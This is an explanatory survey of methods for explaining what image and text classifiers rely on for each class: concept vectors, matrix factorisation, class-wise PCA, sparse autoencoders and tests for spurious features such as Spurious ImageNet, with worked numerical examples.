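Here ∇h(a) lists the slope of the class score with respect to each activation, and the dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photographs have slopes (2, 1), (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Their values of S are 2.0, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

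This score resembles a measure of coverage, but S can be positive even for a zebra whose stripes are out of view, because S describes what would happen if the activations moved towards stripes. The score also depends only on the sign of S, so 0.2 counts as much as 2.0. In the last hidden layer, the score can only be 0 or 1, because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations and its slopes are therefore the same for every input.

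Any set of photographs produces a vector, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed a misleadingly high score for dots in the zebra class. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector depends on the random sample and on chance in training the linear classifier, so a score from a single run is unreliable.

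To test the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The test favoured TCAV in one respect, because the analysts already knew that the candidates were the picture and the caption.

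On standard image networks, TCAV confirmed that red matters for classifying fire engines and stripes for classifying zebras. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". But TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, and a vector may be named for the wrong concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that users tend to assume a trained vector captures the concept they had in mind.

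### Finding concepts without naming them

Two later methods do not require choosing concepts in advance. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes ACE, which cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail. ACE resizes each segment, passes it through the network, and clusters the segments by their activations. It then removes segments that fit their cluster poorly, treats each remaining cluster as a candidate concept, and uses TCAV to score the concept's importance.

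Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For these classes, the network seems to need only the parts, in any arrangement.

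ACE puts every segment in exactly one cluster, although a segment may show both a beak and a feeder. It also discards properties that occur in only a few images, such as grass in a single photograph of a police van. Discarding them keeps the list of concepts short but can hide a rare spurious feature.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. CRAFT starts from images that the model assigns to the class, including its mistakes. It takes random crops of these images and stores their activations in a table A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

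½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose the vector for "beak" is (2, 0, 1) and the vector for "feeder" is (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 0, 2) then contains two units of beak, and one with (2, 3, 2) contains one unit of each. Because the entries of U and W can't be negative, concepts never cancel each other, which tends to make them easier to recognise. The solution is generally not unique, so a different run may divide the same activations into somewhat different concepts.

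Fel and colleagues also scored importance differently, because the slopes that TCAV uses become noisier in layers further from the output. They multiply the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1 and record how much the class score varies. A concept's importance is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. The measure includes effects that depend on several concepts at once, but doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

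If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. This helps because later layers merge different properties of a class. When people were asked whether a crop fitted better with the crops for the original concept or with those for a narrower concept from the earlier layer, both experts and non-experts chose the narrower concept about 75% of the time.

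One of CRAFT's examples explains why a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

### Six concepts per class, and a test of them

ACE and CRAFT first extract concepts and then score them. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, reverse the order, so that the factorisation only receives activations that support the class. Their method works as follows:

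1. Take up to 60 images that the model assigns to the class, whatever their true labels. The images come from data that the model did not see in training.
2. Record the activations in one hidden layer. In the convolutional networks they use, each position in this layer corresponds to a region of the image and has its own list of activations.
3. Compute how much each position contributes to the class score. Set the activations to zero where the contribution is negative, and multiply them by the contribution elsewhere.
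4. Factorise the result into six concept vectors.
5. For each vector, search 50,000 images for the crops whose activations point most nearly in the same direction, and show these crops to the user.

Step 3 computes the attribution with DeepLift, which compares the activations with those for a blank white image. The method averages the attribution over 20 copies of the input image with added noise.

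If the crops show what the model uses, they should be enough to produce the label. Herdt and Otero Baguer test this for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by stacking the best crop for each of the six concepts into a single image and feeding it back to the model. A crop from a photograph of a basketball might include the ball itself, so they repeat the test using only crops from images that the model assigns to other classes.

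In the test for the class "basketball", a ResNet50 labelled the six source images balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, but it labelled the stack of crops from them "basketball". The table gives the share of classes for which the test succeeded. The robust model is a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Model | Layer | Crops from any image | No crops from images assigned to the class |
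|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | last convolutional | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet34 | last convolutional | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| Robust ResNet50 | last convolutional | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet50 | earlier | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet34 | earlier | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| Robust ResNet50 | earlier | 22.0% | 14.0% |

A random guess would be right for about one class in 1,000, so even the weakest result is far above chance. The 71.0% is the most impressive result because the model had not assigned the class to any of the source images. It suggests that, for most classes, the six crops together are enough to produce the label, even without their surroundings or a sensible arrangement.

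The design of the network probably accounts for part of the difference between layers. In a ResNet, only an average over positions and a weighted sum separate the last convolutional layer from the class scores, so a crop whose activations resemble those that raised the score in other images should also raise it, wherever it appears. The earlier layer is a harder test because several more layers process the crops together. The crops are also smaller there, 32 by 32 pixels instead of 74 by 74. Herdt and Otero Baguer still use the earlier layer for most of their examples because its concepts may be easier for people to interpret.

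The robust model's lower results could mean that its explanations are worse, or that it is less easily misled by an image that contains no basketball. Herdt and Otero Baguer point out that their method could produce adversarial examples. When they excluded images assigned to the intended class, the average probability of that class was 0.19 for the robust model and 0.62 for the ordinary ResNet50.

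The test doesn't show that any one of the six concepts is necessary. Testing that would require leaving crops out. It also doesn't show how many members of the class contain each concept. The factorisation produces this information, as the amounts in U, but the method discards it. Even when the test succeeds, people can misinterpret the crops. In a model that detects tumours in tissue images, the crops for one class seemed to show whole islands of tumour cells, but images generated from the same vectors suggested that the model responded only to island edges with a particular orientation.

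Herdt and Otero Baguer advise against trusting the explanation for classes that fail the test. One of these classes led them to a different kind of explanation.

### Explaining a class against a rival

For the robust model, the six concepts for Alaskan malamutes looked almost the same as the six for Siberian huskies, a similar breed. Both sets showed mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur. When Herdt and Otero Baguer fed the malamute crops back into the model, it gave a probability of only 0.14 to "Alaskan malamute", 0.16 to "Siberian husky" and 0.37 to a third breed, "Eskimo dog". The concepts may well have been common to malamutes, but they also fit similar breeds.

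The features that distinguish a class depend on which other classes it is compared with. Ears and fur distinguish malamutes from buses, but not from huskies. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore train a linear classifier to separate activations that support one breed from those that support the other. They keep the activations on the malamute side of the boundary, give more weight to those further from it, and factorise them into six concepts as before. The crops for these new concepts raised the probability of "Alaskan malamute" to 0.50.

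Three of the new concepts had not appeared when Herdt and Otero Baguer explained malamutes alone: paws on grass, grass, and the tops of human heads. Grass and people don't determine whether a dog is a malamute, so the model may have learned spurious features. To test this, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 images the model had labelled "Siberian husky". They also pasted in a black patch as a control.

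| Image | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the cut-out person made malamute as probable as husky, but adding the black patch did not, so covering part of the image can't explain the change. This is good evidence that the cut-out matters, but weaker evidence about people in general, because all 60 images contained the same person, whom Herdt and Otero Baguer had cut from an image labelled "Alaskan malamute".

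They also tested the boundaries between many other pairs of classes. They took images of one class, moved their activations across the boundary towards the other class, and recorded whether the predicted label changed to that class. Using the best of ten step sizes and requiring a probability of at least 0.1 for the new class, this worked for 79.5% of pairs in the robust model but only 34.3% in the ordinary ResNet50. The crop test ranked the two models in the opposite order, so neither test gives a general ranking of how well the method explains different models.

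In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) factorise a class's activations into ten concepts, then use integrated gradients to divide the difference between two class scores among them. Because they start from the model's own scores, they avoid a problem with linear classifiers, which can separate two dog breeds by a property that the model ignores. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the score for "beagle" and 4 to the score for "English foxhound". The concept is strong evidence for a beagle compared with most other classes, but it lowers the beagle's score relative to the foxhound's by 1.

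Visser and colleagues found a concept of this kind among the beagle concepts in a ResNet50. It pushed the model towards foxhound over beagle. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the class scores more than removing two random ones. The new ranking also did better than ranking by ordinary class importance, especially at finding concepts that favour the other class. They caution that the sizes of the concept scores are less reliable than their order and sign, because the factorisation loses some information.

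Sometimes a class is distinguished from a similar one by the absence of a feature. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows that ImageNet models contain neurons whose activation falls when certain patterns are present. These neurons seem especially useful for telling similar dog breeds apart, such as Border Collies and their close relatives. Methods that illustrate a concept with its most strongly activating crops are poorly suited to finding such absences.

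### A different threshold for each class

A model may also use the same activation for more than one class. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found an activation that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. The method gives each activation a separate threshold for every class in which it matters.

VisionLogic first selects a few activations for each image. It ranks the activations in the last hidden layer by how much they add to the score of the assigned class, and includes them one at a time until that class has the highest score. For example, if the assigned class is "hummingbird", its three largest contributions might be 5, 3 and 1, while the same activations contribute 6, 0 and 0 to "jay". Jay leads by 6 to 5 after the first activation, but hummingbird leads by 8 to 6 after the second, so the selection stops there.

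An activation's threshold for a class is the lowest value it had in the class's training images where the method selected it. Geng and colleagues use only correctly classified images to set the threshold. If the method selected an activation in three hummingbird images, where its values were 4, 7 and 9, it counts as active in any hummingbird image where it is at least 4. For negative activations, the rule is reversed. When the method selected an activation in new images and the class already had a threshold for it, the value passed that threshold more than 97% of the time.

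VisionLogic finds what an activation responds to by blurring regions of an image until the activation no longer passes its threshold. This links a region to an activation by intervention, not just by correlation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the blur itself may cause part of the change in activation, because blurred images are unlike those in the training data.

They found that activations often pass the threshold without being selected. In one class of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, one activation was active in 78.1% of images but selected in only 10.0%. An unselected activation can still contribute to the score. In the hummingbird example, the third activation adds 1, although the selection stops before reaching it. Because the threshold is the lowest selected value, one unusual image can lower it enough that an activation counts as active in most of the class.

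Geng and colleagues also tested whether concepts help people predict a model's output, in a study with 465 participants. For a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves, people who saw VisionLogic's explanations were 1.25 times as accurate as those who saw none. The figure was 1.01 for ACE and 0.89 for CRAFT, so CRAFT's explanations made people slightly less accurate. But Fel and colleagues had reported 1.53 for CRAFT and 1.15 for ACE in a similar task. The later study used adapted datasets, and each team's own method did best, so the ranking isn't settled. Neither study found a method that helped people with the harder task of predicting when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

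### Models that classify from concepts

Another option is to build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts for an input, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those predictions. The weights for each class form a class-level explanation without further analysis.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, build a concept bottleneck model from an existing classifier. They extract concepts from the classifier's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few components from a long list. GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, names each concept and marks which of up to about 1,000 images contain it. They then train one layer to predict the concepts and a second to predict the class from them.

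The resulting model's weights show which concepts two classes share and which separate them. For example, "modem" and "radio" share concepts for antennas and for ports and switches, but indicator lights count towards "modem" and control knobs count towards "radio".

Keeping explanations short reduces accuracy somewhat. When an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contributions to a class score, the new model classified 72.18% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.15% for the original. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reported a smaller drop with a different method. The method used CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space, and rewrote each image's representation as a sum of the representations of a few short descriptions. Accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a classifier that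 used the full representation.

High accuracy does not prove that the concepts mean what their names suggest. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier method with random words, and the method matched the original classifier on a dataset of bird species using only one or two of these words per prediction. The method had looked for each concept only in images of the classes that concept was supposed to describe, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning a class. After they corrected this, real concepts did slightly better than random words in short explanations. With ten or more concepts per prediction, random words did about as well as real ones in both the corrected method and their own.

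The choice of concepts can also hide the features that matter most to someone looking for faults. Gong and colleagues prompt a language model to give low scores to concepts that describe shortcuts, such as the background, and remove those concepts. This might delete the feeder from the list for hummingbirds, but information about the feeder could still reach the classifier through remaining concepts whose names don't mention it.

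Both methods also produce a new classifier. Their explanations apply to that classifier, and the original may assign the same labels for other reasons.

### Concepts that are present but not used

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output, and a concept vector can make this information look important. This is the most serious objection, and it applies to any method that represents a concept by comparing examples.

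Suppose a network that classifies skin lesions has two activations. The first measures signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and the second responds to the round frame of a microscope lens. The melanoma score equals the first activation. If the frame appears mostly around melanomas in the images an analyst uses, the average activations might be (3, 2) with the frame and (1, 0) without it. The difference, (2, 2), is the concept vector. The melanoma score rises in that direction, so the TCAV score for the frame is 1, even though the frame doesn't affect the melanoma score.

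Repeating the test with other random photographs wouldn't help, because the images with the frame would still mostly show melanomas. If the frame were equally common around harmless lesions, the averages might be (2, 2) and (2, 0). The vector would then be (0, 2), and the melanoma score would not change along it.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found this error in a real network. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope frames, then examined it with datasets in which they had added frames to more and more of the melanomas, raising the correlation between frame and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which measures how well a simple classifier can predict a concept from the activations, attributed up to 12% of the importance to the frame. TCAV-style vectors also gave it substantial importance throughout. The correct importance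 was zero, because the network could not have learned to rely on frames that were absent from its training images.

ICON, the method developed by Rane and colleagues, considers all the concepts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. By this measure, the frame explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers for every dataset. In a second experiment, they trained networks on data with frames in up to 90% of the melanomas, and the frame's share of the variation in the final scores rose from about 0% to 43%. Early layers encoded the frame whether or not the network was trained with frames, but only the networks trained with frames carried it through to the output.

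ICON only estimates how important each concept is. In simulated images where Rane and colleagues knew the true importance of every concept, its error in two late hidden layers was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. Someone also has to name the concepts and label images for them. ICON measures how much of the variation these concepts leave unexplained, and a large unexplained share may mean that an important concept is missing from the list.

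Interventions are a more direct check. Concept erasure removes a direction from the activations to test whether the class score changes. In the two-activation example, erasing (2, 2) would lower the melanoma score because the vector mixes the frame with the signs of melanoma, while erasing (0, 2) would leave the score unchanged. An intervention can therefore repeat the original mistake if the vector comes from badly chosen example images.

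## Splitting a class score into components

A concept vector can pick up information that has no effect on the class score. We can avoid this by splitting the score itself into parts. The split is exact in the last hidden layer, where the class score is the sum of the products wz plus a constant b. Here z is the activation of one unit and w is its weight for the class, so wz is that unit's contribution to the score. A unit with zero weight contributes nothing, however large its activation. In the skin-lesion example, the activation for the microscope frame has zero weight in the melanoma score, so the frame is not among the score's components.

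This gives 2,048 contributions for every image, which is too many to read. Many units also respond to several things, because 1,000 classes share them. Some methods therefore select a few units, and others combine units into components.

### Ranking single units

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi average each unit's contribution over the training images that a network assigns to a class, and keep the five units with the highest averages. They use a robust network, one trained to resist adversarial examples, because its units tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Five crowd workers then judged each unit by looking at the five class images that activated it most, heatmaps of those images, and copies altered to activate it even more. A unit counted as spurious if most workers thought it responded to the background or to a separate object. Across 232 classes, 160 of the 1,160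 units were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious.

Ranking features by their average contribution favours those that are common in the class. If a feeder adds 6 to the hummingbird score but appears in only 15% of the photographs, while plumage adds 2 in all of them, their averages are 0.9 and 2. The feeder ranks lower even though it adds three times as much where it appears. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units in fourth and fifth place than higher up, and suggest that a thorough search may need to examine more than five units per class.

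The top units can also duplicate each other. For "badger", Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the five units had the same five most activating images. For "groom", four units had very similar images, but the crowd workers labelled three of them spurious and one core.

### Class-wise neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, and apply it to each class separately:

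1. For each training image x whose true label is the class, list the contributions ψ(x) = (w₁z₁, w₂z₂, …).
2. Average these lists over the class to get ψ̄, and subtract ψ̄ from each list.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, the sum of (ψ(x) − ψ̄)(ψ(x) − ψ̄)ᵀ over the images. It records which units' contributions rise and fall together.
4. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of this matrix. They are perpendicular directions of length 1. The contributions vary most along v₁, then along v₂, and so on.

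There are as many eigenvectors as units, so together they account for the whole of ψ(x) − ψ̄:

ψ(x) − ψ̄ = [(ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v₁] v₁ + [(ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v₂] v₂ + …

The entries of ψ(x) add up to the score minus b. Adding up the entries on both sides therefore gives

score = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + (sum of the entries of ψ̄) + b

αⱼ(x) = (sum of the entries of vⱼ) × [(ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vⱼ]

Here αⱼ(x) is the contribution of component j to the score of image x. The last two terms of the score are the same for every image.

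In this example, a network has two units and a class has four photographs, A to D. The average contributions are (5, 3), and the covariance matrix has rows (36.5, 18) and (18, 26). Its eigenvectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), whose entries sum to 1.4 and 0.2.

| Photograph | Contributions of the units | Minus the average | α₁ | α₂ | Score without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 6) | (4, 3) | 7 | 0 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
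| B | (1, 0) | (−4, −3) | −7 | 0 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| C | (3.5, 5) | (−1.5, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 |
| D | (6.5, 1) | (1.5, −2) | 0 | −0.5 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 |

For photograph A, the distance along v₁ is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, and multiplying this by 1.4 gives 7. If A shows a feeder and B doesn't, the first component may represent the feeder, even though neither unit responds to the feeder alone. An average over the class would rank the first unit above the second, 5 to 3, but would not show that the two rise together.

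The second component barely affects the score because its two entries nearly cancel. PCA orders components by how much the contributions vary, not by how much the score varies. A direction whose entries add up to zero could have a large variance and no influence on the score.

### Finding 322 spurious features in ImageNet

A network with 2,048 units has 2,048 components per class, so Neuhaus and colleagues selected a few to look at. They first took the 128 with the largest variance. For each, they generated a picture by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make αⱼ as large as possible. They then kept the ten components whose pictures got the highest probability for the class. If a picture shows only a feeder and the network assigns a high probability to hummingbird, the feeder is probably enough to trigger that label. This step also needs a robust network,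 because with an ordinary one the pictures would look like noise.

For each of the ten components of every class, a machine learning researcher looked at the generated picture, the five training images with the largest αⱼ, and heatmaps of the regions that raised αⱼ. A component counted as spurious if the picture mainly showed something outside the class, all five images contained it, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object.

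Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and produced 337 candidate spurious features. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes. One was the hummingbird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%.

The approach in *Salient ImageNet*, later extended to all of ImageNet, found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes. But its standard was looser, because only a majority of the crowd workers had to agree, and a feature could count even if it never triggered the label alone. To compare the methods fairly, Neuhaus and colleagues applied PCA to the same robust network and looked at the top five components. These components duplicated each other much less often than the top five units did. The worst class for single units had 28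 pairs of identical images, while the worst for PCA had ten. The top units for "hummingbird" all showed similar pictures of birds, and none revealed the feeder.

### Photographs of the feature without the class

Because a generated picture is weak evidence about real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by αⱼ and looked for those that contained the feature but not the class object. Four classifiers labelled photographs of graffiti "freight car" and photographs of eucalyptus leaves "koala". They also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes.

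The test on feeders was partly circular, because the researchers had used the classifiers to select the photographs. They also collected ten feeder photographs without consulting any model. The robust network labelled six of the ten "hummingbird", with an average probability of 0.57. This is good evidence that a feeder alone can be enough to produce that label, although ten photographs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

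The researchers then built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people confirmed that each photograph contains the feature but not the class object. At least two of the four classifiers also had to mislabel each photograph, so the dataset contains hard cases and cannot show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

They score a classifier by comparing the probabilities it gives a class for these photographs with those it gives for ordinary test photographs of the class. The score, known as the AUC, is the chance that a random test photograph gets a higher probability than a random photograph of the feature alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the classifier doesn't distinguish the two groups. The table gives averages over the 100 classes, and its last column shows the effect of a correction called SpuFix.

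| Network | Training data | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |

The robust network's low score is probably somewhat unfair, because its own components determined which photographs the researchers considered. But the other networks also rely on many of the same features, which suggests that this reliance comes mainly from the training data. ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, has separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird. Further training on ordinary ImageNet removes part of this advantage, lowering the ViT-B's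 score from 0.931 to 0.917.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors. The ConvNeXt-L with the larger training set scored 0.93 for "quill" because it was usually more confident when there was a quill, but it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". It also gave the label "puck" to every photograph of ice hockey without a visible puck. The puck in the training images is often tiny or out of view, so the network may never have learned what one looks like.

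### Removing a component from the score

Because the components add up to the score, subtracting one changes the score by a known amount. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever it is positive:

corrected score = score − sum of max(αⱼ(x), 0) over the spurious components

If the first component in the worked example were spurious, removing its positive contribution would lower photograph A's score from 15 to 8, while B would keep its score of 1. Neuhaus and colleagues leave negative contributions in place because they have a different meaning.

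The correction requires no retraining. On the ten feeder photographs, it reduced "hummingbird" labels from six to three and the average "hummingbird" probability from 0.57 to 0.13. On ten photographs of flags without a visible flagpole, it reduced "flagpole" labels from seven to zero. The robust network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, since the class object was out of view.

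To correct another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in its contributions that varies most closely with αⱼ across the class's training images, then remove the positive part of the component along that direction. The gains are smaller (see the table), perhaps because the matching direction is only approximate or because those networks depended less on the features to begin with.

### Newer models

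The comparison includes only networks available by 2023, and later evidence about the dataset is limited. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) reports that the photographs don't mislead every classifier in the same way. Some of the dataset's "hummingbird" photographs were labeled "sulphur butterfly" instead. A better score on Spurious ImageNet could therefore mean that a model makes different mistakes rather than fewer.

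Tests on other images suggest that newer kinds of model still have the problem. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP was less sensitive to spurious correlations when it classified pictures by comparing them with written class names than when a linear classifier was trained on its image representations. *SpurLens* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, a language model that can process images, by asking it to describe photographs in detail. The model mentioned an object that wasn't there in 8.8% of the photographs with strong spurious cues for that object, compared with 1.4% of those with weak cues.

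### Starting from the model's mistakes

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a tool for finding what misclassified images have in common rather than what raises a class score. Barlow selects the 20 units of a robust network that are most informative about whether a classifier will be wrong, and trains a small decision tree on them. Each branch of the tree has an error rate (the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong) and an error coverage (the share of the class's errors that fall in the branch).

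An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the training images of purses. Barlow split these images by the activation of a unit that seems to respond to buckles. Images with low activation had an error rate of 41.8%, compared with about 21% for the rest, and accounted for 64% of the errors. A buckle is a real part of many purses, so Singla and colleagues call the feature overemphasised rather than spurious.

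The tree can also start from assigned labels to find false alarms. Of the images that the network labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, 20.9% were mislabelled, including 31.8% of those without a visible collar. But errors were easier to explain by true label. For 59.6% of classes grouped by true label, Barlow used a single split to find a branch that had over a fifth of the class's errors and an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average. It found such a branch for only 21.1% of classes grouped by assigned label.

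Barlow can miss spurious features that lead to correct predictions. If a model correctly labels every hummingbird at a feeder and nearly every other hummingbird, the tree has hardly any errors to explain. Singla and Feizi give this as a reason to rank units by their contribution to the score instead. Barlow's units also usually come from a different network than the one under study, so a split in the tree shows only that a feature is associated with errors.

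### How a sparse autoencoder works

The components in PCA have to be perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than units. A network may distinguish far more properties than it has units, and nothing guarantees that their directions are perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts for their bottleneck model, remove both limits:

1. Record the activations a of one layer for a large number of inputs.
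2. Pass each list through an encoder, f = ReLU(W(a − b) + d), which produces a much longer list. The encoder in one aircraft classifier turns 768 activations into 8,192 numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Keep the list sparse, for example by setting everything except the k largest numbers to zero, or by penalising large totals during training.
4. Rebuild the activations with a decoder, â = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b, where each v is a fixed direction.
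5. Adjust W, b, d and the directions until â is as close as possible to a.

Each number in f is a feature of the autoencoder. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the decoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal three units of the first direction plus four of the second, or five units of the third alone. The autoencoder is trained to favor the description that uses fewer directions. People work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

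Nothing in this training involves class labels, so the link to a class has to come from somewhere else. In the last hidden layer, it can come from the class weights w:

score = f₁(w · v₁) + f₂(w · v₂) + … + w · b + w · (a − â) + constant

If the weights for "hummingbird" are (2, 1), the third direction contributes 5 × (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = 10. The class score is again a sum, but it now includes an error term, w · (a − â), for the part of a that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. That part could contain a rare spurious feature.

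CLIP's score for a class isn't a plain sum of components, because it is a similarity measure that also depends on the length of the image's representation. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each feature's activation by the slope of the score with respect to that feature. They found hundreds of features that matter for a class but match none of the expected names well. Many came from words with several meanings, compound nouns or writing in the image.

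### Linking features to labels by counting

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) connect a text classifier's features to labels by counting. Their example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features, at most eight of which can be active for each token (a word or part of a word). For each feature, they take the articles that activate it at least once and count how many have each combination of true and assigned label.

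A user can then rank the features by a chosen combination. One ranking might show which features most often occur in articles that the model labels "business" although they are about technology. Another might show which features accompany the label "sports" regardless of the true label. One feature that responds to match statistics has a strong association with correctly classified sports articles. (HypotheSAEs, a related method, uses such features to propose descriptions of a dataset in words.)

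These rankings score each feature by the share of articles containing it that have the label, which is the graded version of sufficiency from the hummingbird table. They don't use coverage, so a feature that occurs in only one article could score 100% for sports if that article is labeled sports. The tool displays how often each feature is active, which helps users notice such rare features. But users can't tell from these counts whether the model uses a feature.

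Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five doctoral students, who found the rankings helpful but had doubts about some of the features. The students also wanted to see groups of features that occur together, since the tool treats each feature separately.

### Training an autoencoder with labels

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) uses class labels to train an autoencoder that learns a table M with one row per feature and one column per class. An entry near 1 means the feature belongs to the class. The entries have a fixed sum, so they can't all be high. With 16,384 features and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each feature can belong to 40 classes on average, but some belong to only one and others to many.

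An image's match with a class is the share of its active features that belong to the class. If eight features are active in a photograph and six of them belong to "hummingbird", the match is 0.75. Training changes both the table and the features to raise an image's match with its true label relative to its match with other classes.

Stępień and colleagues work out which table would be best in a simplified case, where the features are fixed, every image has the same number of active ones, and the training ignores matches with wrong classes. A feature should then belong to a class if

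log [ P(active | class) / P(active) ]

is above a cutoff. This resembles distinctiveness, but the cutoff falls as the feature becomes more common, in such a way that P(active) cancels out. The rule is really a threshold on coverage, so a feature for sky would belong to every class with enough sky. In their experiments they also penalise matches with wrong classes, and this should favour distinctive features.

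They tested the method on CLIP's representations of ImageNet. For the three versions of the method, the average similarity between the table learned from the training images and one computed from new images was 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The best ordinary autoencoder reached 0.56. Choosing the class with the highest match gave the correct label for 75% to 80% of new images, though an ordinary autoencoder did so for 76% with a table computed after training.

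ClasSAE's labels are better, but it rebuilds the activations less accurately than most of the ordinary autoencoders and spreads a class over more features. One test removes the features most closely tied to a class and measures how much more this harms recognition of that class than of others. With 20 features removed, the version that Stępień and colleagues recommend scored 0.06 and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.45. With 600 removed, they scored 0.52 and 0.05. An explanation that needs hundreds of features is hard to read, even if every feature has a reliable label.

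The table also comes from true labels and CLIP's representations, not from any classifier's scores. It describes how CLIP's features could separate the classes, but a classifier built on CLIP might use only some of those features.

### Unstable components

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can differ substantially because training starts from random numbers. Stępień and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, and they trained every autoencoder five times. The overall scores hardly changed between runs, but the features may still have differed. If a feeder feature appears in one run and not in the next, its absence from a list is poor evidence that the network ignores feeders.

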